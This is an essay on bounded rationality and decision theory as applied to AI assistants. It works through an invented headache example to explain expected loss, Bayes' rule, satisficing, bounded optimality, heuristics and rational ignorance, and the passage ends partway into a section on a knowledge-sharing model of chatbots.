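# Bounded Rationality and AI Assistance: Missing Information, Misvalued Outcomes and Costly Mistakes

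## The parts of a decision

Bounded rationality is rationality for agents with limited information, time and computing power. The American social scientist Herbert Simon introduced the term in the 1950s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Simon wanted to replace the "economic man" of standard theory with an account that suits the minds people actually have. Economic man knows every option and its consequences, and can calculate which option is best. Real people know little about most things and have to choose anyway, so a choice that turns out badly may still have been sensible, given what the person knew and how long they had to think.

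This view matters for anyone who builds or uses software meant to prevent costly mistakes, because a person who lacks a fact needs different help from a person who misjudges what an outcome is worth. People already bring decisions with serious stakes to chatbots. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one health reason, such as finding out what is causing a symptom, based on a June 2026 survey of 3,488 people.

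### Options, states and outcomes

Decision theory, the study of how to choose when one is unsure what will follow, breaks a choice into a few parts. The options are what the person can do. The states of the world are the uncertain facts, outside the person's control, that affect how each option turns out. An outcome is what happens to the person if they choose a particular option in a particular state.

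The statistician Leonard Savage developed the best-known version of this scheme in 1954. In Savage's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains, people have beliefs about states and desires about outcomes. This separates how likely something is from how bad it would be. People mix the two in everyday talk. For example, "it's probably nothing" can mean that the danger is unlikely, or that the speaker would rather not think about it.

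This example and its numbers are invented and are not a guide to real headaches. Someone at home in the evening gets a sudden headache and can either go to hospital or stay home. The cause is already either serious or harmless, and the person's decision won't change which it is. Going to hospital carries a loss of 10 in both cases, for the journey, the wait and the missed evening. Staying home carries a loss of 400 if the cause is serious, because treatment comes too late, and 0 if it is harmless. Among people with a headache like this one, 5 in 100 have a serious cause.

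The 10 and the 400 are losses, not sums of money. They measure how bad each outcome is for this person. Philosophers and economists more often use utility, where higher is better, and a loss is a utility with the sign reversed.

The loss from choosing hospital is only 10 even when the cause is serious, because the numbers leave out any harm the illness would do under either option. That harm would add the same amount to both options, so it would cancel when we compare them. The 400 is the harm that the delay adds.

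### Expected loss

The expected loss of an option is its average cost over everything that might be true, weighted by probability. To find it, take each state in turn, multiply the probability of that state by the loss the option would bring in it, and add up the results. In symbols, for an option *a* and states *s*:

EL(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × L(*a*, *s*)

P(*s*) is the probability of the state, L(*a*, *s*) is the loss from choosing *a* when *s* holds, and Σ means "add up over all the states". For the headache, staying home has an expected loss of 0.05 × 400 + 0.95 × 0 = 20, and going to hospital has an expected loss of 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 10 = 10.

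| | Serious cause (5%) | Harmless cause (95%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to hospital | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Stay home | 400 | 0 | 20 |

So the person should go, even though the headache is very probably harmless. If the probability of a serious cause is *p*, staying has an expected loss of 400*p* and going has a loss of 10, so going is better whenever *p* is above 10/400, or 2.5%. The risk of 5% is twice that threshold.

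Doctors have used the same reasoning for decades in the threshold model, which goes back to Pauker and Kassirer. *The threshold model revisited* describes how the model finds the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have equal expected utility. A doctor or patient should choose treatment above that probability and decline it below. The general version has four outcomes, because the patient may be ill or well and treated or untreated. Let H be the harm of treating someone who is well and B the benefit of treating someone who is ill. Setting the two expected utilities equal gives a threshold of H/(H + B). For the headache, H is 10 (the wasted trip) and B is 390 (the 400 avoided, less the trip), which gives 2.5% again.

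The action threshold, the probability of disease above which a clinician treats, varies widely with the stakes. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria with a suspicious lung lesion. Clinicians may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy. A doctor who treats an improbable case of malaria and holds off on chemotherapy for a probable cancer is therefore being consistent.

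These calculations need losses with meaningful sizes, not just a ranking of outcomes from best to worst. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Suppose that staying dry without the umbrella has utility 10, staying dry with it 5, and getting wet 0. Taking the umbrella then has expected utility 5 and leaving it has 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the ranking is the same, but taking the umbrella has expected utility 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the walker should leave it. Changing the units or zero point of the scale does not affect the choice. Doubling every loss in the headache example, or adding 7 to each, changes neither the better option nor the threshold.

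Some theorists interpret the probabilities in a decision as a person's degrees of belief, others as objective chances, and others as the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants. In the headache example, the 5% is the true risk, meaning the share of such headaches that have a serious cause, and the expected losses of 20 and 10 are based on it. The person may believe the risk is different. Someone who puts it at 1% will calculate an expected loss of 4 for staying home, less than the 10 for hospital, and will stay. That calculation is correct for a 1% risk, but at the true risk the expected loss of staying home is still 20.

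People can choose well without doing this arithmetic in their heads. A second reference article titled *Decision Theory* describes expected utility as a way of assessing the results of people's decision procedures, whatever those procedures are. For example, a person with a headache might go to hospital because a friend once ignored one and regretted it, and they would still have made the choice with the lower expected loss.

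The best-known reason to doubt that people should choose the option with the highest average utility comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who in the early 1950s described a pair of choices between lotteries with 100 tickets. In one version, the first choice is between a certain $2,400 and a lottery that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many people take the certain $2,400. The second choice is the same except that those 66 tickets pay nothing under either option, which leaves a 34% chance of $2,400 against a 33% chance of $2,500. Many of the same people now choose the chance of $2,500. No set of utilities for the three sums gives both of their choices the higher average, because the only change affects both options equally. Many people still find nothing irrational in the pair after seeing this explained.

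Allais's case is a difficulty for the claim that every rational person minimises expected loss, but it is a weaker objection to using expected loss to judge advice. An assistant gives the same kind of advice to a great many people, and across that many people the expected loss is close to the average loss they suffer. The objection also doesn't affect the headache example, because going to hospital is the option whose loss is certain, so giving the worst case extra weight strengthens the reason to go.

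### Realised loss

Realised loss is how much a person actually loses from a choice, luck included. It is usually higher or lower than the expected loss. Going to hospital with the headache is the better choice, but in 95 cases out of 100 nothing is wrong, and the person who went has lost 10 while a neighbour who stayed home with the same headache has lost 0.

Anyone who compared the two the next morning would probably conclude that the neighbour had the better judgement. The advantage of going to hospital shows only when losses are added up over many people. If 100 such people all go to hospital, they lose 1,000 in total. If all 100 stay home, 95 lose nothing and 5 lose 400 each, for a total of 2,000. This assumes exactly 5 serious cases, which is the average for a group of 100. In a group of 20, there is a better than one-in-three chance that no case is serious, and staying home would then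 look like the right choice.

A single outcome is therefore weak evidence of whether a decision was good. Serious causes turn up more often under some rules for sending patients home than under others, but it takes many cases to tell a good rule from a lucky one. People who face the same choice many times are best placed to learn from their own outcomes, and few people get sudden headaches often enough to do so.

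### Signals

A signal is anything a person can observe that is more likely in some states of the world than in others. Symptoms, test results, friends' opinions and chatbot replies can all be signals. People use signals to update the probabilities they assign to those states.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a stiff neck accompanies 80% of serious headaches and 20% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 people with the headache, 50 have a serious cause, and 40 of them have a stiff neck. The other 950 have a harmless cause, and 190 of them have a stiff neck. So 40 of the 230 people with stiff necks are seriously ill, a risk of about 17%. This is well below 80% because harmless headaches are much more common. Among the 770 people without a stiff neck, 10 have a serious cause, a risk of about 1.3%.

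The general form of this calculation is Bayes' rule. The new probability of a state is its old probability, multiplied by how likely the signal is in that state, and divided by how likely the signal is overall:

P(*s* | signal) = P(signal | *s*) × P(*s*) / P(signal)

For the stiff neck, that is 0.8 × 0.05 / 0.23, or 17%. Statisticians call the old probability the prior and the new one the posterior.

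The stiff neck matters to the decision because the risk is above the 2.5% threshold with one and below it without one. With a stiff neck, staying home has an expected loss of about 70, compared with 10 for going to hospital, so the person should go. Without one, the expected loss of staying home is about 5, so the person should now stay home. Ten of the 770 people who stay home for this reason will turn out to have a serious cause and a realised loss of 400, even though they made the right decision.

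Other signals are informative but don't change the decision. If a symptom occurred in 60% of serious headaches and 50% of harmless ones, having it would raise the risk from 5% to about 6%, and not having it would lower the risk to about 4%. Both figures are above the threshold for going to hospital, so the person should go either way and doesn't need to check for the symptom.

### What an AI assistant is

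The term "AI assistant" covers three kinds of software: a chatbot that waits for a question, a checker that interrupts, and a system that recommends an action. Each becomes involved in a decision differently, though a single product can work in all three ways, sometimes in one conversation.

With a chatbot, the person describes the headache and reads the reply. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 15% of US adults use chatbots to help decide whether to go to a doctor, which is nearly the same as the headache decision. The reply is a signal in the sense above as long as the chatbot tends to reply differently to people with serious causes than to people with harmless ones, but only people who think to ask receive it.

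A checker monitors what the person is doing and interrupts when it detects a likely mistake. A health app might alert someone who records a sudden headache and then sets an alarm for the morning. The person does not have to ask for help, but every alert takes some attention, including false alarms. If the app raises an alert for most of the serious headaches and few of the harmless ones, the absence of an alert should lower the person's estimate of the risk, just as the absence of a stiff neck did.

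A system that recommends "go to hospital" or "stay home" must use losses as well as probabilities, whether its designers wrote the losses in or it learned them in training. A system that assigns a loss of 10 to going to hospital and 400 to staying home with a dangerous illness will recommend hospital at any risk above 2.5%. One that assigns 10 and 100 has a threshold of 10%, so at a risk of 5% it will tell the same person to stay home. Both systems may have estimated the risk correctly. A person who sees only "stay home" cannot tell whether the system estimated a low risk or gave the danger less weight than they would have.

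## Rationality without omniscience

Staying home with the sudden headache is the worse choice, with an expected loss of 20 against 10 for going to hospital. Whether it is also irrational depends on what we can fairly expect of someone at home in the evening with a headache and no medical training. Simon thought people fall short of the standard theories both because they lack facts and because they can't work out everything that follows from the facts they have.

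### Rational and omniscient agents

In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, Russell and Norvig (1995) use a story to illustrate the difference between ignorance and bad reasoning. Someone walking along the Champs-Élysées sees an old friend across the street. There is no traffic, so they start to cross, and a cargo door that has fallen off a passing airliner kills them. An omniscient agent, who knows how each action will turn out, would not have crossed. Russell and Norvig still count the crossing as rational, because the person had every reason to expect it to go well. Being able to detect the falling door would have saved the person without making them any more rational.

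On their definition, what is rational depends on the standard of success, everything the agent has perceived so far, what it already knows about its surroundings, and the actions it can take. A rational agent picks the action with the best expected score given these, and how the action turns out does not affect whether the choice was rational.

Under this definition, ignorance is a good excuse only when the person could not easily have removed it. Someone who steps into a busy road without looking has perceived nothing that tells them about the approaching truck. Russell and Norvig answer that crossing without looking is too risky given what the person already knows about busy roads, and that looking is itself an available action with a large expected benefit. Checking for a stiff neck takes a few seconds, so a person with a sudden headache who never checks is in much the same position as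 the pedestrian.

### The cost of working things out

A rational agent in this sense may be ignorant of the world, but it still has to work out the best action from what it knows, which can be hard. Decision theorists usually avoid this difficulty by assuming logical omniscience, which means that the agent knows everything that follows logically from its beliefs.

Savage saw this was a problem for his own theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes a 1967 passage in which he imagines a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. The digit follows from the definition of pi, so someone who is logically omniscient already knows it. To comply fully with the theory, an ordinary person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage therefore thought some departures from the theory were laudable. He wondered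 whether one could build the cost of thinking into the theory, and suspected, but could not prove, that this would lead to paradox.

Suppose naming the thousandth digit wins $10. A guess is right one time in ten, so it is worth $1 on average, while working out the digit is worth the full $10. Doing that by hand might take days, so a sensible person guesses. Someone with a phone can look the digit up in seconds, so guessing is a poor choice for them, even though they are no better at arithmetic.

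Later theorists tried to account for a person's uncertainty about a digit that is already fixed. The British statistician I. J. Good proposed replacing the digit with an accomplice who knows it and reveals only part of what they know. The person can then be uncertain in the ordinary way about what the accomplice knows, although this changes what the uncertainty is about. Other theorists kept perfect rationality as the standard and measured how far a person's probabilities depart from it. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti wanted to allow only states of the world that a finite procedure could verify. These proposals make it easier to describe the person's uncertainty, but they don't measure the effort needed to remove it.

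The stiff-neck calculation has the same structure as the bet on pi. Under logical omniscience, anyone who knows the percentages that go into it already knows that the risk is 17%. In practice, many people who know the percentages would not work out the risk.

Simon's *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976) distinguishes two kinds of rationality. Behaviour is substantively rational when it is the right way to reach a given goal under given conditions. Simon's example is choosing the cheapest diet that supplies enough protein, vitamins and minerals at known prices. The correct answer is the same for everyone. Behaviour is procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation, which in this example depends on how the person finds the diet. An omniscient being would not need procedural rationality, because it would see every consequence of a set of facts as soon as it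 had the facts.

For many problems, a method that is certain to find the best answer takes too long to be useful. Simon mentions the travelling salesman, who wants the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Comparing every route would find it, but with 20 cities there are about 60 quadrillion routes, so a salesman who has to leave in the morning needs a quick method that finds a good route.

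### Satisficing

People who can't compute the best option must choose in some other way. Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes one: a person decides what would be good enough, examines options one at a time, and takes the first that qualifies. Simon called this satisficing, and he called the level that counts as good enough the aspiration level.

Simon's main example is a house seller who regards $15,000 as acceptable and takes the first offer that reaches this figure. This rule treats offers of $16,000 and $25,000 as equally satisfactory, even though $25,000 is plainly better. Simon defended it on the grounds that the seller usually has to accept or refuse the $16,000 before finding out whether anyone will offer more. He added that such a crude scale is a fair approximation when each extra dollar matters less to the seller than the one before.

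The aspiration level rises when good options turn up easily and falls when they don't, so a seller who asks too much will eventually ask for less and end the search. People may also look for new options instead of lowering their standards. Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one choice could bring either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to compute the odds. They were extremely reluctant to choose from the options in the problem and tried to invent safer ones.

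Satisficing can greatly reduce the work of searching for a good choice. Simon estimated that a middle-game chess position allows about 10²⁴ legal sequences for the next sixteen moves, eight by each player. By looking only for a line that led to a clearly won position, he could cut the search to fewer than 100 sequences in each of the two positions he tried.

In its general form, Simon's rule is to look for an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. Suppose the person with the headache counts any loss below 50 as tolerable. Going to hospital meets this standard because the loss is 10 whatever the cause, but staying home does not because the loss might be 400. The person goes to hospital, which is the right choice, without using a probability. They would also go if the risk of a serious cause were one in a thousand, when staying home has an expected loss of only 0.4. So the rule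 works well for the headache partly because the risk happens to be high enough.

### Four benchmarks

We can now say more exactly what a person's choice might be compared with. In each case the measure is expected loss.

The omniscient benchmark is the expected loss of someone who always knows the true state of the world. This person goes to hospital when the headache is serious, losing 10, and stays home when it is harmless, losing nothing. The expected loss is 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.5.

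The rational benchmark is the lowest expected loss achievable with the information the person actually has. Someone who can't tell serious headaches from harmless ones has to treat them all alike, and the better option is hospital, with an expected loss of 10. In symbols, the two benchmarks contain the same terms in a different order:

omniscient = Σ P(*s*) × min L(*a*, *s*)

rational = min Σ P(*s*) × L(*a*, *s*)

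Here "min" means the lowest value over the options *a*. Only the omniscient person finds out the state before choosing. P(*s*) is the probability of state *s* given any signal the person has seen, such as a stiff neck.

The bounded benchmark is the lowest expected loss the person could reach with any decision method available to them, counting the effort of thinking as part of the loss. It can't be lower than the rational benchmark, because the rational benchmark allows every method and leaves out the effort of thinking.

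Actual behaviour is the expected loss of what the person in fact does. For someone who stays home it is 20.

| | Knows the cause | Pays for thinking | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniscient | Yes | No | 0.5 |
| Rational | No | No | 10 |
| Bounded | No | Yes | 10 or more |
| Actual (stays home) | No | Yes | 20, plus any thinking |

The gap between the person who stays home and the omniscient person is 19.5. Missing information accounts for 9.5 of this, the difference between 10 and 0.5. Careful thought would not recover any of it, though a test that revealed the cause would. The other 10 is avoidable error, since the person could have gone to hospital and knew enough to choose it. Anyone who compared every patient with the omniscient benchmark would conclude that even those who chose perfectly were doing twenty times worse than they should.

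This split assumes that the person knows, or could work out from what they know, that about 5% of such headaches are serious. If everything they had heard suggested 1%, staying home would be a reasonable decision based on bad evidence, and it would be odd to blame the loss on their reasoning. We therefore need to know what information a person had before we can say how much of their loss was avoidable error.

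### The best a limited agent can do

Satisficing describes how limited agents might choose, but not which of the many possible shortcuts they ought to use. Russell and Subramanian make this criticism in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) and offer a standard that fills the gap. They start from perfect rationality, which means always taking the action with the highest expected utility given the information so far. Working out that action takes time, so no real agent can be perfectly rational except in trivial environments. A chess program that searched every line to the end would eventually find the right move, but its clock would run out long before then.

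Their alternative is bounded optimality. A program is bounded-optimal for a particular machine if no other program that can run on it has a higher average performance across the situations the machine may face, weighted by their probability. Computing for too long lowers a program's average, just as choosing badly does. Because the comparison includes only programs the machine can run, the standard is always achievable.

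In an example from the paper, a machine has three procedures for choosing an action. They take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give results worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 respectively. A deadline will fall at an unknown moment in the next 10 seconds, with every moment equally likely. The 7-second procedure has a 30% chance of finishing before the deadline, so running it alone is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on average. The 5-second procedure has a 50% chance and is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the machine knew it had the full 10 seconds, it should run the 7-second procedure, but under this uncertainty the 5-second one is better.

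Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the same standard to people. They ask which mental strategy would make the best use of a person's limited time and brainpower, and treat the answer as a hypothesis about how people think. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) gives the underlying calculation. The agent should carry out the computation *c* for which the expected utility of the action that looks best after *c*, minus the cost of *c*, is highest. Economists have a related theory, rational inattention, in which attention is the scarce resource.

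The quantity to minimise is the expected loss of the choice plus the loss from the time and effort spent making it. Adding the second term changes nothing for the sudden headache taken alone, because "go to hospital" is a policy that requires no thought and has an expected loss of 10. The effort of thinking matters once the person has to distinguish this headache from everything else that might be wrong on a given evening.

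Suppose there are ten kinds of evening complaint, all equally common. Nine are minor, with a 0.25% risk of something serious, so staying home has an expected loss of 1, while going to hospital still has a loss of 10. The tenth is the sudden headache. Someone who thinks carefully about every complaint stays home for the nine and goes to hospital for the tenth. Their average loss is (9 × 1 + 10)/10 = 1.9, plus the loss from the time and effort of thinking. Someone who always stays home without thinking has an average loss of (9 × 1 + 20)/10 = 2.9. If thinking a complaint through adds a loss greater than the difference of 1, and the person knows no other way of deciding, always staying home is the best they can do, even though their expected loss on headache nights is still 20.

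A third option, the rule "go for a sudden headache, stay for anything else", would do better than both. It takes almost no effort once learned, and it lowers the average loss to about 1.9. A doctor, a friend or a chatbot could explain the rule in one sentence, and always staying home would then no longer be the person's best option.

### Deciding how long to think

Weighing the effort of thinking against its benefits raises an old worry. If I should think only as long as the benefits are worth the effort, I have to work out how long that is. Working this out also takes effort, so I should first decide how much effort to put into it, and so on without end.

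Simon's house seller shows how quickly the difficulty appears. In an appendix to the 1955 paper, he works out the best acceptance price for each day, which is the amount the seller can expect to get by refusing today and setting the best prices from tomorrow onwards. Suppose a seller has three days to sell and each day receives one offer of $10,000, $15,000 or $20,000, all equally likely. On the last day the seller must take whatever comes, which is $15,000 on average. An offer of $15,000 is therefore just acceptable on the second day, and a seller who waits until then can expect about $16,700. On the first day, the seller should therefore hold out for $20,000.

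The method works, but the seller has to know the chances of every offer on every later day to find one acceptance price. Russell and Subramanian argue more generally that deciding how best to think about a problem is often harder than solving it.

Simon answered that people don't do this calculation. A real seller starts with a high price, watches what people offer and adjusts until one of the offers is acceptable. Simon called this "a more bumbling kind of rationality". It stops the regress because the habit of adjusting doesn't rest on a further calculation. He accepted that one could describe such habits as optimal by including a suitable cost of computing, but he thought this missed what was new about them. In 1976 he wrote that the problem had changed from describing the best solution to finding a practicable way of reaching a reasonable one.

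Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress differently. They apply the standard to the whole program, across all the situations it will face, so the program doesn't have to work out that it is the best one. A designer can do that in advance. People have no such designer, so resource-rational theorists assume that evolution and learning have done a similar job. That is an empirical claim, and it could be true of how people see and move but false of how they choose a pension.

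I find this a good answer for someone evaluating a decision from outside, who can take time to work out the bounded benchmark, just as a chess commentator can spend an hour on a move that the player made in ten seconds. It is less useful to the person with the headache, who still has to decide when to stop thinking. Simon distinguished how to behave given one's limits from how to extend them. An assistant that works out the risk in a second extends those limits and makes the question of how long to think much less important.

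### Costs chosen to fit

A more serious objection is that assuming a cost of thinking can make nearly any habit look rational, however foolish. The person with ten kinds of complaint who always stays home is behaving optimally if thinking costs 2 and making an error if it costs 0.5. An observer who sees only that the person always stays home can assume any cost above 1 and call the behaviour rational.

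This objection is correct about explanations that fill in the cost afterwards. Lieder and Griffiths similarly complain that earlier psychologists often explained errors by "bounded rationality" without saying what the bounds were or how they limited performance. An account that vague would fit infinitely many mental mechanisms. They propose specifying the limits first, holding them fixed, and deriving the strategy that makes the best use of them, so that the explanation can turn out to be wrong.

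Applying the same costs to everyone also helps, because researchers then cannot choose new costs to make each participant look rational. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) treats thinking as a set of elementary operations, each with its own cost, and scores a planning strategy by its expected reward minus the expected cost of those operations. It scores computer algorithms, computer-discovered strategies and people in the same way.

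If the effort of thinking explains the person's behaviour, that behaviour should also change when thinking becomes easier. If they stay home only because it is too much trouble to work out which complaints are dangerous, they should go to hospital for a sudden headache once they know the one-sentence rule about it. If they learn the rule, remember it and still stay home, the effort of thinking was not the main reason. A defender of the explanation could always add another deterrent, such as the embarrassment of a false alarm. That may be right, but it is a claim about what the person minds and needs separate evidence.

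Commentators on the 2020 article questioned whether resource rationality can tell us how people should think. In their reply, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) present it as a methodological advance that extends rational models to the processes people use to think, why these differ between people and how they could improve. That claim seems safer to me. The approach can show that an apparent mistake would be sensible for someone with certain limits, but whether the person has those limits has to be measured.

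*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) notes that recent AI safety proposals have taken up resource rationality because it is hard to align a system with people who have limited cognitive abilities and perhaps no rational preferences. A system that overestimates how much effort thinking takes its users will treat their mistakes as sensible ways to save effort and leave them uncorrected. If it underestimates that effort, it will keep interrupting people who had good reason not to think longer.

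### Simple rules and uncertain environments

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer claims that in uncertain environments, a simple rule that ignores information can lead to better decisions than an attempt to optimise, even when thinking takes no time or effort. He therefore rejects the view presented so far, that a shortcut is a second-best method people use because the best one takes too much time or effort.

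Gigerenzer's approach, ecological rationality, grew out of Simon's work. Simon's 1955 paper dealt mostly with limits inside the chooser, and its promised sequel, published in 1956, dealt with the environment. According to Lieder and Griffiths, Simon thought a good strategy has to suit both. Gigerenzer and colleagues later catalogued simple heuristics, or rules of thumb, that do well because they fit the environments in which people use them. One is take-the-best, a rule for judging which of two things is larger or better. A person using it looks at the most reliable clue first, decides on that clue if it separates the two, and otherwise moves to the next, without adding the clues together.

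Ignoring information can help because an optimiser has to estimate the quantities it optimises, and estimates from limited experience are often wrong. Suppose nobody has published the 5% figure for sudden headaches, and a careful person works from the 20 cases they happen to have heard about. They take the share of serious cases among the 20 as the risk, and go to hospital if it is above the 2.5% threshold. One serious case is enough, since it makes the share 5%. But there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 was serious, in which case they estimate the risk at zero and stay home. Their expected loss is 0.36 × 20 + 0.64 × 10, or about 13.6. A neighbour who always goes to hospital for a sudden headache, without estimating the risk, has an expected loss of 10.

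The simple rule matches the rational benchmark here, which is also 10 and which no rule can beat. It did better than someone who optimised badly by putting the risk at zero after hearing of 20 harmless headaches. A standard correction, which starts by treating every level of risk as equally likely, gives an estimate of 1 in 22, or 4.5%, which is high enough for the person to go to hospital. Defenders of optimisation can say that Gigerenzer's evidence counts only against crude versions of it. Gigerenzer's side can answer that the correction depends on its starting assumption, and that in a new situation nobody knows which assumption is right.

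How well the simple rule does also depends on the environment. If only 1% of sudden headaches were serious, the expected loss would be 4 for staying home and still 10 for always going. The person who learns from 20 cases would now usually stay home and lose about 5.1 on average, half as much as the neighbour. Someone therefore has to find out whether a simple rule suits the situation. For a common medical complaint, researchers can collect thousands of cases, which mostly removes the advantage of ignoring the evidence. I expect Gigerenzer's argument to matter more where cases are few or conditions keep changing, as with starting a business or choosing a career.

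Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who founded the heuristics-and-biases tradition, also thought that people rely on rules of thumb, but they were mainly interested in the systematic errors that result. In one of their experiments, which Simon describes, participants had to combine new evidence with what was probable beforehand. Their estimates ignored how reliable the evidence was and appeared to ignore the prior probabilities too. Someone who reasoned this way about the stiff neck might put the risk that the headache is serious at 80%, because 80% of serious headaches come with a stiff neck, when the risk is 17%. Simon also mentions Ward Edwards's review of experiments in which people made the opposite mistake and changed their minds too little. Whether people overreact to evidence or ignore it seems to depend on the details of the task.

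Researchers in the two traditions can interpret the same behaviour differently. In an experiment that Simon reports, people have to predict the next symbol in a random sequence in which 70% of the symbols are of one kind and 30% of another. Always predicting the common symbol would be right 70% of the time, but almost nobody does this. People look for a pattern and end up predicting each symbol about as often as it appears, which makes them right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

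On the heuristics-and-biases reading, this is simply an error that loses 12 correct predictions in every 100. On the ecological reading, it is to be expected from people who are used to sequences that do have patterns, such as the weather or a bus timetable, and who have no reason to believe that this one doesn't. Lieder and Griffiths list several supposed biases, including the gambler's fallacy and misconceptions about randomness, that researchers have explained by differences between the laboratory task and people's familiar environments.

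Both sides accept the 58% and the 70%. They disagree about what would happen if people stopped looking for patterns altogether. This matters to anyone designing a checker, an assistant that interrupts when it detects a mistake. A warning that there is no pattern to find would save people money at a roulette table, but it would harm someone who has noticed that they get headaches whenever they skip a meal.

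## Why people know little about most things, and what an assistant adds

The rational benchmark takes a person's information as given, and on most questions people have very little. Few of us know how a boiler works, what fees our pension charges or which headaches are dangerous, and we mostly get by. Economists and philosophers have explained why this is normal, and their explanations help show what an AI assistant can add.

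### What it costs to find out

In *The Economics of Information* (1961), the economist George Stigler started from the fact that sellers charge different prices for the same thing. In February 1959, Chicago dealers quoted between $2,350 and $2,515 for identical Chevrolets. A buyer can find the lowest price only by asking around, which takes time.

Suppose half the sellers of an item charge $2 and the other half charge $3. A buyer who asks one seller pays $2.50 on average. Asking two lowers the average to $2.25, asking three to about $2.13 and asking four to about $2.06, so each extra enquiry saves half as much as the one before. If an enquiry takes 10 cents' worth of time and the buyer has to decide in advance how many to make, they should make three, because the third saves 12.5 cents and the fourth only about 6. Even with the right number of enquiries, one buyer in eight will find only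 $3 sellers and overpay.

Stigler compared ignorance to subzero weather. People can spend enough to keep its effects tolerable, but eliminating them entirely would be wasteful. The Christian Science Monitor's *A Stigler forte* quotes his later view that people "try to be informed to the extent it pays to be informed." Rational ignorance means choosing not to learn something because learning it would take more time, effort or money than it is worth.

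The usual source for this idea is the American economist Anthony Downs, who applied it to voters in the 1950s in work that includes *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957). Suppose the worse candidate would leave a voter $20,000 poorer, and one vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election. Finding out which candidate is better is then worth at most a fifth of a cent to that voter. In a passage from his book that DBx (2017) quotes on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, Downs argues that voters benefit from a well-informed electorate whether or not they are well informed themselves, so each has a motive to leave the work of becoming informed to others. Since everyone has the same motive, the election doesn't reflect what the voters would want if they knew more.

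The car buyer bears the consequences of their own ignorance, while the voter's ignorance mostly affects other people. An assistant that makes learning easier will therefore do more for the buyer. Even if learning about the candidates takes only a minute, that minute is worth more than the fifth of a cent the voter can expect to gain from it.

Stigler also noticed that a buyer in a completely new market doesn't know how much prices vary, and so can't tell how much searching is worthwhile. He left this problem for others to solve. People face the same problem with knowledge in general, because they have to guess what a fact is worth before they have it. Someone who has never heard that a headache can be dangerous has no reason to look up which ones are.

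### Depending on other people

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that nobody could collect all the useful knowledge in one place. Much of it concerns circumstances at a particular time and place, such as which ship is about to sail half empty or which machine is idle, and only the people on the spot have it. Hayek thought that prices let others act on this knowledge without having it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why it is scarce.

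In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the American philosopher John Hardwig described a physics paper with 99 authors. None of them could have done the whole experiment alone, so each could know the result only by trusting the others. Hardwig concluded that a layperson can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence for it, as long as they have good reason to think an expert has it. It is often more rational for someone without medical training to defer to a doctor about a headache than to judge it alone.

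This moves the difficulty to deciding whom to trust. A patient can check that a doctor has a licence or ask for a second opinion. Someone using a chatbot has to judge how reliable it is on a particular question, usually without knowing the subject.

### Knowing that one doesn't know

Someone with a headache may know that they can't tell dangerous headaches from harmless ones. They can look up the difference, ask a friend or open a chatbot. If they don't bother, that may be rational ignorance.

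Another person may be sure, without good grounds, that the headache is just tension. They see no reason to ask, because they think they already have the answer.

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, psychologists at Yale, found in 2002 that people easily overestimate how well they understand the way things work. In their first study, 16 graduate students rated their understanding of 48 things, such as a zip, a flush toilet and a cylinder lock, on a seven-point scale. Each student then wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them and rated their understanding again. They gave further ratings after answering a hard question about each, such as how to pick the lock, and after reading an expert's explanation. The ratings fell once the students had tried to write an explanation, before they received any information about the devices.

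Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker when they asked about facts, procedures or the plots of films. People can easily tell whether they know a capital city, because the name either comes to mind or doesn't. With a zip, they can easily mistake seeing the parts for knowing how they work together. The first study was small, but the drop appeared again with other groups of students.

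A third person may never wonder whether the headache could be serious. This is unawareness, which differs from uncertainty. An uncertain person has considered that the cause might be serious and gives that some probability, perhaps 1%, while an unaware person hasn't considered it and so gives it no probability, not even zero. The unaware person also can't judge whether asking would be worth the trouble, so their ignorance isn't rational ignorance, even if it happens to be harmless. In 1998 the economists Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved that the standard economic model of knowledge can't represent unawareness if unawareness must meet a few plausible conditions.

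### Cunningham's model of chatbots

A chatbot makes it easier to get answers that other people already have. The economist Tom Cunningham models this common view in *A Knowledge-Sharing Model of LLMs* (2025). In the simplest version, a person can answer one set of questions and the chatbot, which learned from public documents, can answer another. The person consults the chatbot on questions that it can answer and they can't.

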